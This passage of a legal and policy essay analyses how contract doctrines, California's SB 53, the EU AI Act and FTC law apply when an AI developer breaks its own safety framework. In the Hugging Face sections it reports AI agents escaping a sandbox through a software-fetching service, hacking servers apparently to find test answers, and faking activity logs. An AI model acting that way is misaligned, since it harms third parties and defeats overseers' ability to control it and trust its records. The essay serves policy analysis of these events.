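If the developer sued, B would want to tell the judge about the missing cyber safeguard. B could try to raise it under the doctrine of unclean hands, which is narrower than its name suggests.

In *Dering v Earl of Winchelsea* (1787), three men had guaranteed the debts of a customs collector, Thomas Dering. When he defaulted, the Crown pursued one of them, his brother Edward, who asked the other two to share the cost. They objected that Edward had encouraged Thomas to gamble. The court made them pay because misconduct bars a claim only if it has "an immediate and necessary relation" to the right the claimant asserts. By contrast, the payment in *Keystone Driller* helped create the advantage that the patent owner wanted the judge to protect.

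The developer's missing safeguard is much closer to Edward's bad influence than to Keystone's payment. B would have a better defence if the developer had invented the records it was using to prove the tracking. B might also have a better defence if the safety framework had required a tool for checking consent and the developer had left it out of B's copy. The developer would then be complaining about a harm that its own breach had made more likely.

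Even then, B would usually defeat only the injunction. Unclean hands traditionally applies only to remedies that a judge has discretion to refuse, so the developer could still claim damages, though they might be small.

*Copyright misuse* is a related defence that can block a copyright claim altogether. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), Lasercomb sold software for designing the steel dies that cut cardboard boxes. Its standard licence barred customers from making competing software for 99 years. Holiday Steel copied the program and sold it as its own. Although Holiday Steel had plainly behaved worse than Lasercomb and had not signed the licence, the appeals court refused to enforce Lasercomb's copyright, because Lasercomb had used it to suppress competition that copyright does not cover. Lasercomb could sue infringers again only after it had ended the misuse.

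Releasing a dangerous model is not copyright misuse, because it does not extend the developer's copyright beyond its legal scope. A ban on using outputs to train competing models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all impose on customers, is more likely to count as misuse. If a court held that it was, B could rely on that defence even though B has no interest in building a model. This is probably B's best defence to a copyright claim, but it would be equally strong if the developer had kept its safety commitments. B would still face the contract claim unless a court voided the relevant term for a separate reason.

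### Limits that protect other people

B's best arguments so far concern whether the developer can enforce the limit. The people B would track might object that enforceability is the wrong issue. The developer wronged other people by releasing its model without a safeguard, and B proposes to treat that as a reason to wrong the people it would track.

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state may suspend or end a treaty if another party commits a material breach of it, much as a customer may leave a contract. Article 60(5) exempts provisions on "the protection of the human person" in "treaties of a humanitarian character", especially those that ban reprisals. If one army starves its prisoners, its enemy may not starve prisoners in return, because the prisoners did not break the treaty, which exists for their benefit.

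The Geneva Conventions on the treatment of war victims also let a state withdraw, but if it gives notice during a war, its withdrawal has no effect until there is peace and the protected people have gone home. Similarly, Firm A may leave the developer whenever the contract allows, but it should keep the clinician rule for as long as any patient depends on the model's recommendations.

This argument does not save every usage term. Most of the examples below come from the terms that Henderson and Lemley collected.

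| What the term mainly does | Examples | Effect of the developer's serious breach |
|---|---|---|
| Protects people outside the contract | Bans on harassment and impersonation; review of medical, legal or financial advice by a professional; B's promise not to track people | None, if the argument from Article 60(5) is right |
| Protects the developer's business | Bans on training competing models and on scraping; Meta's rule that the name of a model built on Llama must begin with "Llama" | The customer may have a good case for release |
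| Restates the law | Bans on illegal weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse material | None, because the law applies without the contract |

Some terms belong in more than one row. A ban on reverse engineering protects the developer's secrets, but it may also stop customers from removing safeguards. A ban on all sexual content protects people from having their faces put on naked bodies. It protects people much less when a novelist writes a love scene between two invented adults, and the developer's main concern there may be its own reputation. Asking who would be worse off if the customer ignored the term in a particular case would be better than sorting whole policies by their headings.

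The row that restates the law raises few problems. A customer may not make nerve gas, whether or not its licence is still in force. Firm A's clinician rule partly belongs in this row, because medical regulators and negligence law already require some care. Firm B's promise matters more, because the law may permit the tracking.

### What the contract would have to provide

The obvious reply is that Agency B signed a contract with a software company, not a humanitarian treaty. States included Article 60(5) in the Vienna Convention because the ordinary rule would otherwise have applied, and contract law has no equivalent exception. The people B might track promised B nothing and paid nothing, and a private contract gives outsiders no rights unless the parties intended it to.

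Under section 309 of the *Restatement*, even a third-party beneficiary who can enforce a contract generally loses that right to the extent that a failure of performance ends the contract. Suppose the developer had a contract with A that let patients enforce the clinician rule. If the developer materially breached it and A was entitled to stop performing, A could normally use that breach as a defense against the patients as well, which is the opposite of the rule in Article 60(5).

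The reply describes contract law correctly, but it helps only a customer that can carry on without the developer's permission and whose conduct the law does not otherwise prohibit. Even if outsiders have no rights under the contract, A still needs a contract to use the model, and its clinics owe their patients a duty of care with or without one. The reply may help B, if copyright doesn't protect its copy and no statute covers the tracking.

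The parties can also agree to something closer to Article 60(5). Home insurance has worked this way for a long time. A bank that lends money for a house usually insists on a clause under which the insurer must pay the bank even if the homeowner burns the house down. The homeowner loses the right to claim, but the bank keeps its own because it did nothing wrong. An AI contract could protect B's strangers in a similar way:

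> The customer will not use any copy of the model to track people without their consent. This promise continues after the agreement ends, for as long as the customer has a copy, and does not depend on the developer keeping its own promises. Anyone whom the customer tracks in breach of this promise may enforce it.

The second sentence prevents B from using the missing safeguard as an excuse. The third means that enforcing the promise does not depend on the developer, which may have lost interest, gone bankrupt or become unwilling to confront a large customer. Many public bodies would hesitate to let thousands of strangers sue them, and some can't agree to it without legislation. B could accept the first two sentences and, instead of the third, let people complain to an independent ombudsman. It could also ask the developer for a matching clause that lets people harmed by hackers using the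 new model enforce the promise to install the safeguard.

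## What a regulator may do when a developer breaks its own framework

A regulator's powers over a developer come from statute, while a deployer's options depend on its contract. A developer's breach can trigger powers that a legislature has already granted, but it does not change most of the regulator's own duties. Similarly, a food inspector who finds rats in a restaurant kitchen can close it, although neither she nor the owner ever promised the other anything. Finding them does not entitle her to search his flat or publish his recipes.

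Safety frameworks are unusual as standards because developers write their own. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have still given them legal effect, and older US laws against deception can also apply to them.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a developer to publish and follow a safety framework if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The framework must cover catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

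The penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, applies when a developer fails to publish or send a document the Act requires, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a serious incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

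A $1 million penalty for the hypothetical developer that released a model without its cyber safeguard would be less than Firm A alone paid to use the model for a year. The total could be higher if a judge counted each day the model was on the market as a separate violation, but the Act does not define a single violation. Stelling and colleagues think it is legally unclear even what counts as violating a framework.

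The ban on false statements covers materially misleading claims about whether the developer follows its framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The duty to follow the framework has no such exception, so a developer that misreads its own rule reasonably and in good faith could violate the Act by releasing a model, but not by telling reporters it had complied.

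Employees who blow the whistle can sue a company that retaliates against them, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) adds that they can win only injunctions and legal fees. Customers get no equivalent right. The penalty section also does not let the attorney general take an unsafe model off the market, which is a good reason for him to look at other laws.

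### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories commit to writing a safety framework, following it and giving it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

A signatory that ignores its framework therefore breaks the Code. This does not automatically infringe the Act, but the developer loses its easiest way to show that it complied and must persuade the Commission by other means. OpenAI (2025), which has signed the Code, asked California's governor to treat signatories as compliant with the state's requirements too. SB 53 has no such rule, which seems wise, since a signature shows only what a company has promised to do.

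Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can first demand documents. If they are not enough, it can evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model and its source code. It can then ask the developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

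A *downstream provider*, a customer that builds the developer's AI model into its own system, may complain to the AI Office that the developer has infringed the Act. If Firm A sold its clinic software in Europe, it could describe the missing safeguard and name the provisions it thought the developer had broken. A successful complaint might lead to an investigation or a fine, but it would not get Firm A's money back.

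### Laws against deception

US law lets the Federal Trade Commission act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. That law doesn't require anyone to publish a safety framework, but a company that publishes one and then ignores it may deceive people who believed it.

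The FTC has long treated broken promises in privacy policies as deception. In 2012 it settled charges that Facebook had told users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly made it public. Facebook accepted an order governing its later conduct, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for allegedly violating that order. This sequence is typical because the FTC usually can't collect a penalty for a company's first violation of the general ban on deception. A developer that breaks its framework for the first time might therefore face years of supervision but no fine.

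States have similar laws. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company hid serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal warnings. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists ten counts, including fraudulent misrepresentation and claims under Florida's deception law. The allegations mostly concern harm to the chatbot's users. Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă după scandalul AI-urilor*, citing Reuters, reported that the FTC is also examining several AI laboratories.

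Deception law has the side effect of bearing hardest on developers that make specific commitments, because a developer that promises nothing can hardly break a promise. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring the largest developers to publish a framework, but a developer can still protect itself with vague wording.

### The effect on usage terms

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act | FTC Act |
|---|---|---|---|
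| What the authority has to show | The developer did not follow its framework, or misled people about it | The developer infringed the Act; breaking the Code is evidence of this | The developer misled reasonable consumers about something important |
| Strongest measure | $1 million per violation | Recall of the model, and a fine of up to 3% of turnover | A binding order, with penalties if the developer violates it |
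| What a deployer can do | Tip off the attorney general | Complain to the AI Office, if it is a downstream provider | Report the developer to the FTC |
| Release from usage terms | No | No | Only if a court cancels or rewrites the contract |

SB 53 and the EU AI Act both treat usage terms as part of managing a model's risks. Before releasing a new model, a developer covered by SB 53 must publish any general restrictions on the model's use. The EU AI Act requires developers to include their acceptable use policies in their technical documentation. It would be odd if breaking either law cancelled the restrictions that the law requires developers to disclose.

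The strongest European measure, in which the Commission has a model withdrawn or recalled, would leave deployers with less than they had. A company that depended on a withdrawn model might have to find another, and Agency B might lose the copy it hoped to keep if the model were recalled.

The FTC Act comes closest to releasing a deployer. If the FTC wins a final order against a company and then persuades a court that the practice was dishonest or fraudulent, the court can cancel or rewrite contracts to redress injury to consumers, who sometimes include small businesses. But cancelling the contract would also end Firm A's licence. Rewriting it could in theory remove the clinician rule and keep the licence. For that, a judge would have to think that the developer's false claim about cyber safety had injured A by making it check medical advice, and it is hard to see why a judge would.

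### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first well-known test of SB 53 concerned the wording of a framework. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, and Altman said it was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, alleged that this rating also required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

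OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

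The two sides disagreed about the facts as well as the wording. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on tests it considered reasonable substitutes. The Midas Project replied that an older, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world in benchmarks of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

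The Midas Project's best point is that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before releasing the model. If a developer can choose between two readings of its own rule on the day the rule applies, the duty to follow the rule constrains it very little.

OpenAI could respond that the state shouldn't punish anyone for breaking an unclear rule. American courts take this argument seriously when the government wrote the rule, because people need fair warning of what the law forbids. The argument is much weaker when the company wrote the rule and could have changed it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that SB 53 lets a developer adopt whatever plan it likes and revise it when necessary.

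A judge might first have to decide whether the disputed sentence was part of the framework that SB 53 made binding at the time, because OpenAI now covers its legal duties in a separate document.

The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no public finding or penalty appears to have followed. The episode is therefore a dispute over wording rather than an established breach.

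### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI accepts that its models did this. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. The models could reach the internet only through one internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, got online and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to look for the test answers.

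On 3 August, attorneys general from 15 states wrote to Altman that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told the company to preserve 11 categories of evidence, demanded that no employee suffer for reporting unlawful or harmful conduct, and asked it to stop this kind of test until it could show it could run one safely. They did not accuse OpenAI of breaking its safety framework. The letter could matter in court if OpenAI destroyed evidence, but the attorneys general could not make the company stop its tests without a court order.

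California did not sign the letter. Its law, SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, told lawmakers at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the hack caused none of these. KQED reported that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

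That exclusion is in the part of the definition that covers models deceiving their developer to get around its controls, and it applies only to evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". According to Mission Local, an independent investigation by the research organisation METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Because OpenAI was testing hacking rather than deception, there is a reasonable argument that the exclusion did not apply. The deception would still have had to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and Snow's office could reasonably have concluded that it did not.

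Even if Snow was right about the reporting threshold, that threshold determines only whether OpenAI had to report the hack. A developer could break its framework without causing a reportable incident, or have one despite following its framework fully. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any developer was complying with SB 53.

### California's lawsuit

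Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation in September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced that he was also demanding information about other incidents. He sued on 16 November.

In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta comes closer to the subject of broken safety commitments than the 15 attorneys general did. He alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", misled customers and the public by claiming to test its models in secure conditions under close monitoring, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

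Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and the complaint's title page does not cite SB 53. He can therefore win by proving misleading statements or unfair conduct, without showing that OpenAI broke a particular sentence in its framework. He can also ask a judge to order the company to change how it operates.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and any profits OpenAI gained from the alleged misconduct. Each penalty is much smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but the total can be large if there are many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each violation. The trial judge had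 counted individual communications as violations, including brochures the company sent out.

In the complaint, Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and IBTimes UK cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

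OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had found. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to spend much more on safety. If other laboratories have the same problem, a judge may find it harder to call OpenAI's testing unfair by industry standards, but this would not make OpenAI's statements about its testing any more accurate.

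The court has not ruled. If it found that OpenAI had misled its customers, a customer could cite the judgment in its own misrepresentation claim but would still have to show that it had relied on the false statements. None of the remedies Bonta seeks would change a customer's usage terms.

Others are asking the courts for more. A few days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, seeking a halt to further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.

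### Who decides whether a developer broke its framework

The developer is usually the first to judge whether it has followed its framework. OpenAI's advisory group, for example, helped decide that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the disputed safeguards. If someone objects, who decides next depends on the objection. A California court would decide a claim under SB 53, and the European Commission would decide whether a developer had infringed the EU AI Act, subject to appeal to the EU's courts. A private arbitrator would probably decide what Firm A was owed.

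A judge could penalise a developer for releasing a model without a safeguard in its framework, even if an arbitrator held that the release was not a material breach of a deployer's contract. Both could be right, because the judge would ask what the framework required and the arbitrator would ask what the deployer had bargained for. A regulator's finding could still help the deployer prove that the safeguard was missing without having to inspect the developer's systems.

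Without such a finding, outsiders have to rely largely on what developers choose to publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much outsiders can learn this way. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the US government, on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting unreleased weights from theft. The researchers used the government's wording to divide the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, then searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence. A company scored one point for each question where its documents showed that it had done what that part of the commitment described, and zero otherwise.

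The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure published evidence of compliance, not compliance itself. A company with an excellent secret programme for catching spies among its staff would get a zero for it, while one that described a mediocre programme in a blog post might get a one. The researchers acknowledge this and point out that the companies had mostly not promised to publish such evidence. Some of the commitments also made little sense for companies that mainly use other people's models. So a zero does not prove a breach, and OpenAI's high score in 2024 is poor evidence about how it monitored its agents in 2026.

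The study shows how little an outsider could establish, even with a careful method and hundreds of documents. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because the government set up no way to check them. They recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they have done about it. In September 2026 the leaders of six large technology companies signed another set of voluntary standards at the White House. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* described the standards as a promise of "robust internal controls". Outsiders will have similar trouble checking those controls unless someone independent can inspect them.

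An audit could provide better evidence. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required annual outside audits of leading developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 doesn't require audits. Illinois will require them from 2028.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why an auditor's terms matter. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine what its agents had done. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed something irregular in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Their report was valuable, but a regulator could not use it to determine whether OpenAI had followed its own rules.

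An auditor checking whether a developer had followed its framework would need the right to choose which records to see and to report a breach without the developer's approval. The framework's rules would also need to be specific enough to check. An auditor could quickly establish whether the hypothetical developer had installed its named safeguard. If the framework required only that risks be "sufficiently" low, the auditor could only give an opinion, and the developer could pay another auditor for a different one.

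### What a regulator still owes a developer in breach

A regulator must treat a developer lawfully even after the developer breaks its own framework. The regulator must give the developer a fair process, avoid retaliating against it for its opinions, protect confidential information, stay within its legal powers and keep any agreement it has signed. A breach can end the duty to keep an agreement in some cases. The other duties remain, though the breach may affect what they require.

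A developer accused of breaking its framework is still owed a fair process, because that process exists to find out whether it is guilty. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must share its preliminary findings and let the company respond. A dangerous breach can justify acting first and holding the hearing later. In *North American Cold Storage v Chicago* (1908), the city demanded 47 barrels of poultry that its inspectors considered rotten. The US Supreme Court held that the city could destroy such food without a prior hearing because the owner could sue afterwards. A regulator with the power to suspend a model might make the same argument if hackers were already using the model, but not if the developer had only finished its tests three days late.

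A regulator also may not retaliate against a developer for its speech, even after a breach. Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, found that insurance policies endorsed by the National Rifle Association (NRA) broke state law. The NRA alleged that she then pressed insurers to cut ties with it because it promoted gun rights. In *NRA v Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the NRA's claim to go ahead, even though the NRA did not dispute that the policies were illegal. An AI regulator may penalise a developer for a missing safeguard, but may not increase the penalty because the company criticised the government. A judge found that US officials had punished Anthropic for such criticism. A real breach makes retaliation harder to prove, however, because the regulator can say it would have acted anyway. Free speech also does not protect a developer that deceives its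 customers.

Confidentiality partly protects people other than the developer. Under the California Legislature's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*, the state's public records law does not cover developers' incident reports or their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Publishing a detailed account of how a safeguard failed would help hackers more than the public. The regulator can still use what it learns to enforce the law. Bonta's complaint, for example, made public the number of times OpenAI said it had lost control of its agents.

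A breach gives a regulator no new powers. In the 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over cigarettes, relying partly on evidence that tobacco companies had designed them to keep smokers addicted. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given the agency that authority, and Congress did so in 2009. Similarly, a state regulator can order an unsafe model withdrawn only if the legislature has given it that power. Congress could also take power away from the states. President Trump has signed an executive order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, and if Congress overrode SB 53, California could no longer enforce that law's requirement that developers follow their frameworks.

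An agreement is different because the regulator has made a promise to the developer. In September 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and his Delaware counterpart wrote to OpenAI about several deaths linked to ChatGPT and demanded better safety. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) explained that they had unusual influence because they could delay or perhaps stop the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit business. Bonta said of the improvements he wanted, "We leave it to them for the how." The next month he agreed not to oppose the restructuring, and OpenAI promised, among other things, to keep its nonprofit parent in control and prioritize safety.

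If OpenAI seriously broke that agreement, Bonta could argue that he was free to challenge the restructuring, for the same reason that a customer can stop performing a contract after a material breach. A breach of the company's safety framework would support that argument only if it also broke a term of the agreement. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition of nonprofit groups has asked him to review whether OpenAI is keeping its commitments. He has not publicly declared a breach of the agreement, and he brought his November lawsuit on other grounds.

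Being released from the agreement might not help California's attorney general much. Investors have put billions of dollars into the restructured company, and a judge would be reluctant to undo the restructuring over a failure that an order to improve safety could correct. His power to sue over misleading claims or a broken framework comes from California's statutes, so he has it whether or not the agreement stays in force.
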